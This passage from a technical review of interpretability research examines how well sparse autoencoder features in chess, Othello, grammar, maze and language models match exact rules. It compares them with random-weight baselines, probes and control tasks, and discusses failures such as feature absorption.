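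$$P_g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \phi_{i,t}(x) = 1 \text{ for some high-precision feature } i \text{ for } g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Doing this for every property gives a predicted board. The reconstruction score is the F1 between the predicted and the real board, averaged over positions from another 1,000 games.

To see how the measures differ, suppose a knight stands on f3 in 300 of 1,000 positions. A broad feature is on in 250 positions, 225 of which have the knight on f3. Its precision is 0.90 and its recall is 0.75, so its F1 is 0.82. Three narrower features respond to particular arrangements that include the knight, such as a pawn on e4 and a knight on f3. They are on in 90, 80 and 70 positions, with no overlap, and the knight is on f3 in all of them.

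Coverage for this property is 0.82, the score of the broad feature. Reconstruction excludes that feature because its precision is below 0.95, and combines the three narrow ones. Together they find 240 of the 300 knights with no false alarms, giving an F1 of 0.89. Without the broad feature, coverage would drop to 0.46, the score of the best narrow feature, while reconstruction would stay the same. Karvonen and colleagues found many such narrow features, which they say is why their reconstruction scores are higher than their coverage scores.

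### Comparison with an untrained network

The team repeated the whole procedure on a network of the same design with random weights, and also trained linear probes on the trained models' activations. The best scores for piece positions were:

| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAE, random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
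| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The reconstruction scores are strong evidence for two of the three claims: that the trained models' activations contain the positions of the pieces, and that training put them there, since almost nothing similar appears in models with random weights. The probes score higher than the SAEs, so the SAEs miss some of what the models represent.

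Coverage is harder to interpret because a feature that is always on gets a higher F1 score when the property is common. A chess position has at most 32 pieces spread over 768 properties, so an always-on feature would average at most 0.08. An Othello board holds about 34 discs on average over a full game, so each of the 128 properties is true about 27 per cent of the time on average. An always-on feature would average about 0.4 there, and the trained model's 0.52 is not far above that. Reconstruction avoids the problem because an always-on feature would have a precision far below 0.95.

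The strategic properties in chess vary much more. The table below gives the F1 of the best single feature and of a linear probe, for the trained model and for the random one:

| Property of the side to move | Best feature, trained | Best feature, random | Probe, trained | Probe, random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Is in check | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Can capture en passant | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
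| Can capture the queen | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Has a fork | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Can give check | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| May still castle | 0.82 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Has a queen | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

A feature that detects whether the player still has a queen has an F1 of 0.96, only slightly above the 0.93 reached by the best feature from the random network. Players tend to lose their queens late in the game, so a feature that tracks the move number does nearly as well. The random network also does well on castling, partly because castling has its own notation in the text ("0-0").

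Training raises the score for checks from 0.13 to 1.00, but chess notation usually marks a check with a plus sign, as in "Qxd1+", so the model could get this right by remembering one character. En passant is better evidence that the model tracks the board. This capture is legal only when an opposing pawn has just advanced two squares and landed beside one of the player's own pawns, which may have arrived there many moves earlier. The model has to combine the last move with an older fact about the position, and a single feature predicts the capture's legality with an F1 of 0.90.

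The row for giving check shows the opposite kind of error. Judged by its best feature, the trained model seems to represent this property no better than the random one, but probes score 0.93 on the trained model and 0.19 on the random one. The trained model contains the information, but no single SAE feature isolates it. An always-on feature would also match the random network's 0.52 if the player could give check in 35 per cent of positions.

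Some of the high-precision features are hard to explain as records of strings in the text. One activates when a rook threatens a queen, wherever the two pieces stand. Another picks out moves that answer a diagonal check by creating a pin. The detector for a knight on f3 is weaker evidence by itself, because the text usually contains "Nf3" when a knight is on that square. A trained model that recorded only whether this string had appeared would beat a random network without tracking the rest of the game. A stricter baseline would be a simple rule applied to the move list, such as "Nf3 has appeared and no later move has captured on f3".

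### How an Othello model builds its board features

A correlation between a feature and a property does not show how the model computes the feature. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) studied this in a smaller Othello model with six layers and 1.2 million parameters. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately. The researchers trained a separate SAE on the output of each part to see what it adds to the residual stream.

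The features follow the order one would expect a program to follow when working out a legal move. First-layer features mostly record the current move, such as a disc placed on g-3. From the second layer's attention to the fifth layer's MLP, many features describe the board, for example that the disc on e-2 belongs to the player. The last layer's attention has features for empty squares, and its MLP has features for legal moves. Each legal-move feature directly raises the model's score for that move.

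The team then traced individual features back to the earlier ones that contribute to them. Attention adds up information from earlier tokens, weighted by how strongly it attends to each, so with those weights held constant, a feature's activation is a sum of contributions. One feature in the third layer, at move 8 of a sample game, describes six squares in one region of the board. One part of the attention brought in information about a disc from move 6, when the same player had moved. Another brought in information about three discs from move 7. Their labels changed because discs that were "mine" for the opponent at move 7 are "theirs" for the player at move 8. Information about a disc flipped by the latest move came from move 8. The feature for this flip drew mainly on three earlier features, one for each of three successive moves along the same line, the pattern needed to recognise a trapped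 disc.

This method is more informative than a correlation because it shows where a feature's activation came from and what it feeds into, but it is limited to examples. In the case above, the three largest contributions made up only a small part of the feature's activation, although the team report that most of the others had similar meanings. The method is approximate for MLPs. Its lists of the five most important contributors had an average overlap of 0.68 with the lists found by removing features one by one (shared features as a fraction of all features on either list). He and colleagues did not score their features against a verifier and do not claim that their examples describe the model in general.

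### Whether the game models use the board

The coverage and reconstruction scores involve no interventions, so they leave the third claim open. The best evidence for it in Othello comes from probes. Earlier researchers added a probe's direction for a changed square to the model's activations and found that the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeats this experiment on models that each learned more than one version of the game. The direction from one version could alter the board in another with comparable accuracy even when the two versions' directions were only moderately similar, so directions don't have to be very similar to have a similar effect.

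In chess, researchers now use exact verifiers to choose an SAE before they intervene on the model. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studies Maia-2, a chess transformer trained on games by players of varying skill. The paper selects the SAE whose best features most closely match 93 labelled properties, measured by AUROC, and then uses it for steering. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) steers features in LC0, a much stronger chess model, to link them into chains of reasoning, and checks the chains with targeted interventions.

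Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, ask whether Othello activations also reveal when a move is illegal. They replaced one move in a game with an illegal one and kept the rest, which removes confounds such as the stage of the game. A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. They also built a label-free detector that measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next, since illegal moves tend to produce unusually small shifts. Its AUROC was about 0.68 on the residual stream and 0.75 on the features of the best of eight kinds of SAE. The 0.75 is probably a little high because they compared all eight on the same 500 games. They leave the question of cause to future work.

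In their comparison, board reconstruction also varied widely with the kind of SAE, from 0.464 to 0.938 across the eight kinds at similar levels of sparsity, with around 220 features active at a time. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), by contrast, reports no significant difference between its new design and four others on the chess metrics. It notes that 150 active features is a lot for a model with only 512 entries in its residual stream, so results at this density may not carry over to larger models.

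A model with accurate board features also may not treat the board as a player would. Cao and colleagues describe a finding by Vafa and colleagues that an Othello model trained on championship games would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another opening that led to the same position. A model can therefore do well on legal moves and board probes while still relying on the particular sequences it has seen.

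### Grammars and the Expr counter

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) tested use more directly in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*. They trained small transformers on three artificial languages. Dyck-2 contains correctly matched sequences of two types of bracket. Expr contains arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its operands. The third is a small fragment of English with simple subject-verb-object sentences. Each model has two layers and a 128-dimensional residual stream, and more than 99 per cent of the strings it generates are valid.

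A program can check an Expr string by counting how many expressions are still needed to complete it. The count starts at 1. A digit is a complete expression, so it lowers the count by one. A one-argument operator leaves the count unchanged, a two-argument operator raises it by one, and a three-argument operator raises it by two. The string is complete when the count reaches 0. For a two-argument operator followed by 6, a one-argument operator and 3, the count goes from 1 to 2, 1, 1 and 0.

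Menon and colleagues trained SAEs on the first layer's output and found a feature that activates when the count is exactly 1. Its activation had a correlation of 0.972 with this rule. They take this as strong evidence that the model keeps a count, because the only other method they describe for finding these tokens is much more convoluted. In the English model, the adjective and adverb features had correlations of 0.985 and 0.999 with their parts of speech. In the Dyck-2 model, a feature for being at least 11 brackets deep had a correlation of 0.924.

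If the Expr feature helps determine when the model stops, changing it should change how much the model writes. The team gave the model four unfinished strings, which needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions. As the model continued each string, they clamped the feature, holding its activation at a fixed value at every token. They tried zero, the feature's maximum, and the negative of its maximum in case the feature worked in the opposite direction. The model wrote exactly the right number of expressions in all twelve combinations, although a high value might have been expected to make it stop after one more.

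The adjective feature gave the same result. In this grammar only a noun can follow an adjective, so if the model used the feature to mark adjectives, it should make nouns more likely. The team clamped the feature at eleven evenly spaced values while the model generated text from scratch. Neither the mix of parts of speech nor the share of grammatical sentences visibly changed.

### What the null result rules out

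These features have some of the highest correlations with an exact rule reported in the literature, so it matters whether they really have no effect. The team passed the SAE's reconstruction, including the clamped feature, to the second layer, so a poor reconstruction could have hidden the feature's effect.

Reconstruction quality varied widely. Menon and colleagues measured how often the model still produced valid strings when it ran on SAE reconstructions, and averaged the results over SAE sizes and sparsity settings. For Expr, the figure was 99.88 per cent with TopK SAEs and no normalisation, 33.31 per cent with the older sparsity penalty, and zero with TopK SAEs that normalised both inputs and reconstructions. TopK SAEs without normalisation reached 92.46 per cent for English but 49.27 per cent for Dyck-2.

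The Expr feature came from a TopK SAE without normalisation, the setting with 99.88 per cent, so poor reconstruction is unlikely to explain the result. Because the second layer received only the reconstruction, whatever it used to count must have come through the SAE's other features. Some of these may carry another version of the count. Or they may only record which tokens are digits and which are operators, in which case the second layer's attention could compute the count.

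The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the team clamped only one feature at one layer. The model can finish these strings correctly without a working version of this feature, but it may still use the count, and clamping the feature might have an effect if any others that carry the same information were changed too. The test also used only four prompts and tallied completed expressions, so it could have missed a modest shift in the probability of each next token.

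Setting the feature to zero is an even weaker test than it seems. Three of the prompts need more than one expression, so the feature should already be off when the model begins to write, and setting it to zero changes nothing until one expression remains. Setting it to its maximum is a stronger test for those prompts, because it signals "one left" when two, four or eight expressions remain.

### Mazes, where similar features do have an effect

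Clamping features through a reconstruction sometimes works. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on small mazes written as text. Each input lists the pairs of neighbouring cells that connect, with a semicolon after each pair, then gives the start and the target. The model writes out the path. The two models they examined solved 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of mazes.

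The team trained SAEs on the residual stream after the first layer and looked for features that are active at a semicolon when a particular connection comes just before it. A match alone is not surprising, because the preceding tokens name the two cells. In a more interesting test, the researchers either set the feature for a missing connection to the highest value they had observed or set the feature for an existing connection to zero. They made the change at every semicolon, for 200 examples per connection, and checked whether the model's path fit the altered maze.

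The intervention worked in many cases, and adding a connection worked better than removing one. The two models learned the same task but represented connections differently. In the model with rotary position encoding (a way of representing the order of tokens), one feature stood for each connection. The other model, which learned its position encoding, combined a feature for the specific connection with a general feature for semicolons. Switching on the specific feature alone worked in 35 per cent of cases. Removing connections never worked in this model, but that is weak evidence about the features because the test inputs were longer than the model could handle.

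The maze and Expr experiments both edited features after the first layer and passed the reconstruction on to the rest of the model. One likely reason their results differ is that later layers can recover the edited information more easily in the Expr model. Each maze connection appears only once in the input, and the first layer gathers it at the semicolon. The count in an Expr string depends on every token so far, and a later layer can compute it again from those tokens. No experiment has tested this explanation, for example by clamping every feature related to the count.

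### Training an SAE to find features with effects

Menon and colleagues instead argue from their result that researchers should change how they train SAEs, since the training never refers to the model's output. They added a third term to the SAE's loss, alongside reconstruction error and sparsity.

For each token, the method finds the token in the same string with the most similar feature activations. Call the two sets of activations $z$ and $z'$, and let $h$ be the rest of the model's computation, from the SAE's decoder to the scores for the next token. The method mixes the two sets in a random proportion $\lambda$ and compares the resulting output with the same mixture of the two original outputs:

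$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}} = \mathrm{MSE}\big(h(\lambda z + (1-\lambda)z'),\ \lambda h(z) + (1-\lambda)h(z')\big),$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference. The loss is small when moving part of the way from one token's features to the other's moves the output the same part of the way. Small changes to the features should then have steady, predictable effects.

For English, the new SAEs worked as intended. They had features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and clamping these changed the text in the direction the grammar implies. Raising the adjective features produced more nouns, and raising the verb features produced fewer verbs. The earlier null result for adjectives is more credible now that clamping has been shown to detect an effect in the English model. But the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply once the mix of words shifted noticeably.

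In the Dyck-2 and Expr models, SAEs trained with the new term had no interpretable features, so the method could not show what the Expr counter does. Menon and colleagues suggest that the term favours features with a nearly linear effect on the output. In their English grammar, the words that may follow an adjective, verb or adverb are the same wherever it appears, so the second layer can predict them using only its MLP. Counting and bracket matching need attention, which is much less linear. They tested part of this account by clamping an adjective feature at its maximum and applying the resulting change to one component of the second layer at a time. Changing only the MLP's output reproduced nearly the full effect, while changing only the attention's output had almost no effect.

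The success in English also needs careful interpretation, because the new SAE learned its features partly from how the model responds to changes in them. An effect from such a feature shows that the model's output is sensitive to that direction, but it is weaker evidence that the model was already relying on it.

### When the SAE is responsible for the mismatch

Low correlations can also come from the SAE. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of SAE on a two-layer transformer trained on the same English grammar. A feature in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is on for everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a part of speech only if such a boundary separates that part of speech from the rest. These SAEs had lower F1 scores, and the best level of sparsity differed between parts of speech. The team's own SAE, SpaDE, instead compares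 each activation with learned reference points, and its best features reached an F1 of 1. The grammar and the task were the same for all four, so a weak match with a ReLU SAE would have been a poor guide to whether the model separates the parts of speech. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that such mismatches might also explain null results like Menon's, but they did not repeat the clamping test.

Correlation can also catch failures that other common methods miss. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) built a toy model that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal matched each of the 22 to the SAE feature with the closest decoder direction, without looking at activations. In a deliberately poor SAE, ablating the matched feature had no effect in 17 of the 22 cases, because it was never active when the known feature was present.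 Bal writes in the abstract that these 17 met the usual standard for a match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but only one did. In a later run, 3 of the 18 matches that met the standard were inactive in this way, as were 2 of 22 in a well-trained SAE.

Correlating the SAE feature's activation with the presence of the known feature would have revealed the problem immediately. Nearly all the inactive matches in the later run had the same cause. The toy model had stored two features as opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had assigned that line a single feature, which could activate for only one of the two. Steering in the opposite direction still produced the missing feature, and the effect on that feature's output was 143 to 310 times the average effect on the others. These SAE features had no useful correlation with the property but a strong effect on it, the reverse of what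 Menon and colleagues found for the Expr counter.

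## Correlation without learning, and learning without correlation

In chess and Othello, networks with random weights scored close to zero on board reconstruction, so the trained models must have learned to represent the board. Ordinary text needs more care because some of its rules are simple enough that even an untrained network has features that match them. A researcher who skips the comparison with an untrained network may credit training with a correlation that was there from the start. Conversely, a missing correlation doesn't prove that the model never learned the rule, because the SAE may have split the rule among several features or failed to capture it.

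### Features in networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs in the same way on several versions of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. One version was the trained model, and another was the same model before training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except the embeddings, which give each token its starting vector. As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the activations held no consistent information about the text.

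The team then used Paulo and colleagues' method to score descriptions of 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The trained and random networks' scores were further apart in the smallest models, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

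In an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature activates on the word "trainers", whether it refers to tennis coaches, medical simulators or Asics shoes. These uses share only their spelling. A verifier that checks for the word "trainers" would probably match this feature closely, even though the network has learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve structure already in the input. Suppose a token's vector is a combination $x = Dz$ of a few features, where $D$ holds their directions and $z$ their strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

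$$Wx = (WD)\,z .$$

The features keep the same strengths and only their directions change, so an SAE can still find them in the output. Real layers aren't linear, and in toy experiments random non-linear layers also seemed to make unstructured inputs easier to encode sparsely. The paper leaves open which effect matters more.

A different measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. Let $p_v$ be the share of a feature's total activation, over its strongest examples, that falls on token $v$. The entropy

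$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

is zero for a feature that activates on one token and rises as the activation spreads over more. In trained models it rose from layer to layer. In random networks it tended to be lower and did not rise with depth. Some features of the trained model had both high entropy and an accurate description, which suggests that they respond to a meaning that many different words can express.

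Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. They also partly defend SAEs, arguing that a random network processes its input in a simple way and that the SAE may be describing this correctly. Their scores are averages over features and descriptions, so a particular feature may still match a particular rule far better in the trained model. The comparison with a random network matters most for rules about single words, because a rule that combines distant parts of a text, as the en passant rule combines distant moves, is much less likely to have a match in a random network.

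The choice of random network also affects the conclusion. Trained embeddings can encode facts about a word, such as its usual part of speech, so comparing the trained model with a random network that keeps those embeddings tests what the later layers add. A classifier given only the text is another useful baseline, especially for reward labels.

### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. This tests whether the SAE's training matters, not whether the language model's training does. In the first baseline, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest. In the second, they trained the decoder directions too, but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. In the third, they instead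 fixed the encoder directions, which determine what each feature responds to, and trained only the thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives their results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, with 73,728 features and about 160 active per token. The probing test selects the feature whose mean activation differs most between positive and negative examples of a concept, such as a profession or a news topic. It then fits a classifier to that feature alone, and guessing would score 0.50. The editing test swaps feature values between tokens such as "Paris" and "Tokyo" and checks whether the model's answer about the country changes while its answer about the language stays the same.

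| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Editing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near its start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the baselines match trained SAEs. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

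The last row matters most for feature-verifier correlations because a feature's activation depends on the encoder, so an SAE with a fixed decoder still has learned activation patterns. With a fixed encoder, the best feature beats guessing by 14 points, compared with 22 for the trained SAE, so a random readout provides more than half of the apparent success. In layer 19, where the scores are 0.72 and 0.81, it provides nearly three quarters. But the random features were harder to describe. Only about 30 per cent had a description score above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

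The decoder that stays near its random start can still turn its features toward a concept. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that starting point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these features have almost no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given concept, but 0.6 is already close. Even when they raised the minimum cosine with the starting point to 0.95, a feature could reach 0.31 with a concept. The good editing score is therefore weak evidence that random directions are enough.

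Random features can correlate with a concept without any sampling error. Suppose the concept shifts the activations along one direction, and they otherwise vary equally in all $d$ dimensions. The best of $m$ random directions then has a cosine with the concept's direction of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}} .$$

This is the earlier formula for chance correlations, with the number of dimensions in place of the number of examples. It gives 0.10 for this SAE, but would give nearly 0.5 if most of the variation lay in 100 dimensions, as it might in a real model. More examples would not reduce this correlation, and it would persist on held-out data. Only a comparison with a random dictionary can therefore show how much of a match would occur without SAE training.

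One possible defence is that SAE features represent concepts in groups. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by giving the classifier the five best features for each concept. The trained SAEs outperformed the best baselines by 3.0 to 7.9 per cent, which they treat as marginal. But in three of the four comparisons on Gemma, the lead was larger with five features than with one, which gives the defence some support. They describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

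### Where SAE features win

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) found a larger advantage for SAEs in a study of clinical trials. It compared three sets of features from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: an SAE's 65,536 features, the same number of random directions, and the individual entries of the activation vector, called neurons here. Experts had marked 167 attributes, such as pregnancy, allergy and alcohol abuse, in the eligibility criteria of 1,000 trials. For each attribute, Shen chose the best single feature on half the trials and scored it on the other half. The labels are human judgements, but features are matched to them as they would be to a verifier's output.

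| | SAE | Random directions | Neurons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attributes with F1 above 0.5 | 58 | 19 | 5 |
| Attributes with F1 above 0.7 | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| Mean F1 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Features with a verifiable name | 25% | 4% | 7% |
| Accuracy at predicting whether a trial is completed | 64.8 | 62.9 | 56.9 |

The fourth row covers the features that a classifier selected to predict trial completion. A feature's name counts as verifiable if a language model could use it to pick out passages on which the feature was active, including weakly active ones. The SAE did much better on these features and on the expert attributes. The expert attributes are narrower than most of the concepts in Korznikov and colleagues' probing test, which may be why the SAE's lead is larger than in that test, though the two studies also use different models and scores.

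The SAE had no clear advantage over random directions at predicting outcomes. It led by 1.8 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.2 to +4.9. Its average error in estimating how many people a trial would enrol was 363 participants, compared with 379 for the 107 random directions with the largest weights and 361 for all 408 random directions that the method selected. A classifier can combine many random directions to recover information that none of them isolates. The SAE's benefit is that a single feature more often corresponds to something an expert would recognise.

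### Comparison with ordinary probes

If the SAE's advantage lies in single features, a probe trained directly on the activations should predict labels at least as well. Shen found no clear difference on four tasks between such a probe and an SAE classifier that could use the strength of each feature. On trial completion, for example, the probe scored 70.4 and the SAE classifier scored 69.3.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) show in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* how much comparisons between SAE probes and ordinary probes depend on the baseline. SAE probes that pooled over many tokens appeared to have an advantage, but it shrank when the team added ordinary probes with attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each token. Part of the apparent benefit of SAE features had come from access to more of the text. Some other studies favour SAE classifiers but compare them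 with probes that use only the last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that pooling cannot explain the whole disagreement, because studies on both sides examined it.

SAEs can still be useful for finding rules despite these results. They give researchers a list of features to explore, whereas a probe needs labels for a property the researcher already has in mind. Once a verifier can generate those labels, a probe is the better test of whether the information is present.

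### Control tasks with arbitrary labels

A trained probe can itself create a misleading result, because it may learn to predict labels that the activations do not really encode. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a check for this. To test a probe for parts of speech, they give every distinct word a random tag and keep that tag wherever the word occurs. The language model cannot have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word has which. They define

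$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

A single SAE feature has no weights to fit to the labels, so it cannot memorise them as a probe can. But a search over many features can still find one that correlates with the labels only because the dataset repeats the same names. Suppose a dataset has 20 names with 50 prompts each, and half the names count as "known". A feature that activates on just one of the known names has a correlation of 0.23 with the label. The largest correlation expected by chance among 100,000 features on 1,000 independent examples is about 0.14, so the feature would look significant in a test that shuffles the labels of individual prompts. A control task instead shuffles the labels of whole names, and the feature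 correlates just as strongly with these arbitrary labels whenever its name is in the "known" half.

Critics have questioned the control's design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation, unlike in the real task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the language model scored 74 per cent on random tags and about 94 per cent on real ones. Judged by selectivity, it would be the worst probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper suggested otherwise. A high control score shows that a method can fit arbitrary labels, but not that it did so on the real task.

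### Splitting and absorption

An SAE may also lack a dedicated feature for a rule that the model has learned. A simple example of such a rule is "this token begins with L", which a program can check exactly. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) uses first letters to study two forms of this failure in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs.

In feature splitting, one feature in a small SAE becomes two or more in a larger one. For example, a feature for the letter L might split into one for capital L and another for lower-case l. If each covers half the cases with no false alarms, each has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, while the two together identify every case. To detect splitting, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on the best feature, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever one more feature raised F1 by more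 than a set threshold. F1 for L jumped when they added a second feature, but F1 for N hardly changed. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs.

Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature appears to work but fails on particular words. Suppose the model represents the token "lion" as $\ell + w$, where $\ell$ is a direction for words beginning with L and $w$ is specific to "lion". The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. An SAE could reconstruct this with separate features for $\ell$ and $w$, each with an activation of 1. It could also use a single "lion" feature with the direction $(\ell + w)/\sqrt{2}$ and an activation of $\sqrt{2}$. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second uses one active feature instead of two and lowers the sum of activations from 2 to 1.41, so its sparsity penalty is lower.

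The general L feature must then be off for "lion", or the reconstruction would contain $\ell$ twice. The encoder can do this by subtracting the component specific to "lion":

$$z_L = \mathrm{ReLU}(\ell \cdot x - w \cdot x).$$

This gives $1 - 1 = 0$ for "lion" and 1 for another L word, whose specific direction is perpendicular to $w$. The "lion" feature has absorbed the first-letter information for "lion".

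Absorption lowers recall but leaves precision high. Suppose 1,000 of 20,000 tokens begin with L, and 400 of these are words with features that absorb the letter. The general feature is on only for the other 600. Its precision is 1, but its recall is 0.6, its F1 is 0.75 and its correlation with the rule is 0.77. A linear probe could read $\ell$ from the activations and classify all 1,000 correctly. Adding a second feature to the classifier would help only a little, because each absorbing feature may cover a single word.

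Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs, so features in a larger dictionary can match a general rule less closely. When the rule holds but the feature is off, absorption is a likely cause if the affected tokens come mostly from a few words. If they are scattered across many words, the rule or the feature's label may be wrong.

### Rare properties and what the SAE leaves out

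In TopK SAEs, a feature can also switch off because others are stronger. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a feature that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. For rare features in GPT-2, the rate fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as the number of features allowed per token rose from 32 to 128, although reconstruction improved. The width of the SAE made little difference. The features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for those farthest above it. Some may have dropped out correctly, because they track wording that the paraphrase changed. Still, a verifier that checks meaning could have a low correlation with a feature that narrowly misses the cutoff on many positive examples. Making an SAE less sparse may therefore reduce absorption but make rare features less reliable.

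Other properties never get a feature. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once. Some directions were far more common than others, as in real data. All four kinds of SAE explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, nearly all common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Every direction was in the activations by construction, so if one had no matching feature, the SAE had failed to recover it. The directions occurred independently of one another, unlike real features, so the exact rates may not carry over.

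A high share of explained variance does not rule out this kind of failure. Language models produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions at certain tokens, and these can account for nearly all the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96 per cent of the variance. Outside the single direction that dominated it, they left 33 per cent unexplained. If that direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

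$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside it}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1},$$

which is about 890 for this model.

The dominant direction appears to have little direct effect on correlations. Delisle and Tan removed it before training new SAEs and then fitted classifiers to the 20 most informative features. In every model, average accuracy over four text-classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point. The direction had a much larger effect on which features seemed important under ablation. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart when they retrained the SAE from a different random start. A researcher who looks for a verifier match only among the features with the largest ablation effects could therefore be searching a list that changes from one SAE to the next.

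### When no feature matches the rule

A single feature cannot match some rules, however well the SAE is trained. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a ReLU feature, which has a flat boundary, can separate a concept only if the smallest convex region around the positive examples does not touch the one around the negatives. Suppose a model stores a count from 0 to 5 along one direction. A feature can be on only for counts above 2, but it cannot be on only for a count of 2, because there are negative examples on both sides.

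Two features can pick out a count of exactly 2, one for counts above 1 and the other for counts below 3. But requiring several features to be on at once cannot isolate the even numbers, since any convex region that contains 0, 2 and 4 also contains 1 and 3. A yes-or-no linear probe fails on both the "exactly 2" and "even" rules, even though a linear regression could recover the count exactly. The researcher therefore has to test for the quantity behind the rule as well as the rule. TopK features can have more irregular regions, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

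If a probe succeeds where the feature search fails, as it did for the chess model's ability to give check, the information is present but the SAE has not isolated it. If the probe also fails, on a dataset with plenty of positive examples, the property is probably not easy to read off at that layer and position. The model may still compute it at a later token, or store it in a form that no linear probe can read. Running the same search on a similar rule that a probe can already read from the activations, such as a different first letter, also helps. If the search misses that rule, it was unlikely to find the original one.

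## Features that predict whether code passes its tests

Researchers usually use unit tests to determine whether a program written by a language model works. These tests run the program on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Tahimic and Cheng used unit tests to search a language model for features that predict success or failure, then steered and removed features to see what changed. They published enough figures to check how much their best features predict.

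### Unit tests as an outcome verifier

The model was the base version of Gemma-2-2B, and the problems came from MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a set of about 1,000 short tasks. Each prompt contains a description, three tests and the line "# Solution:", after which the model writes its program. One task is to find the smallest total along a path through a grid of numbers, and in its first test, the correct answer for a 3×3 grid is 8. The model always chose its most likely next token (a temperature of zero), so it wrote one program per problem. A program passes if it satisfies all three tests.

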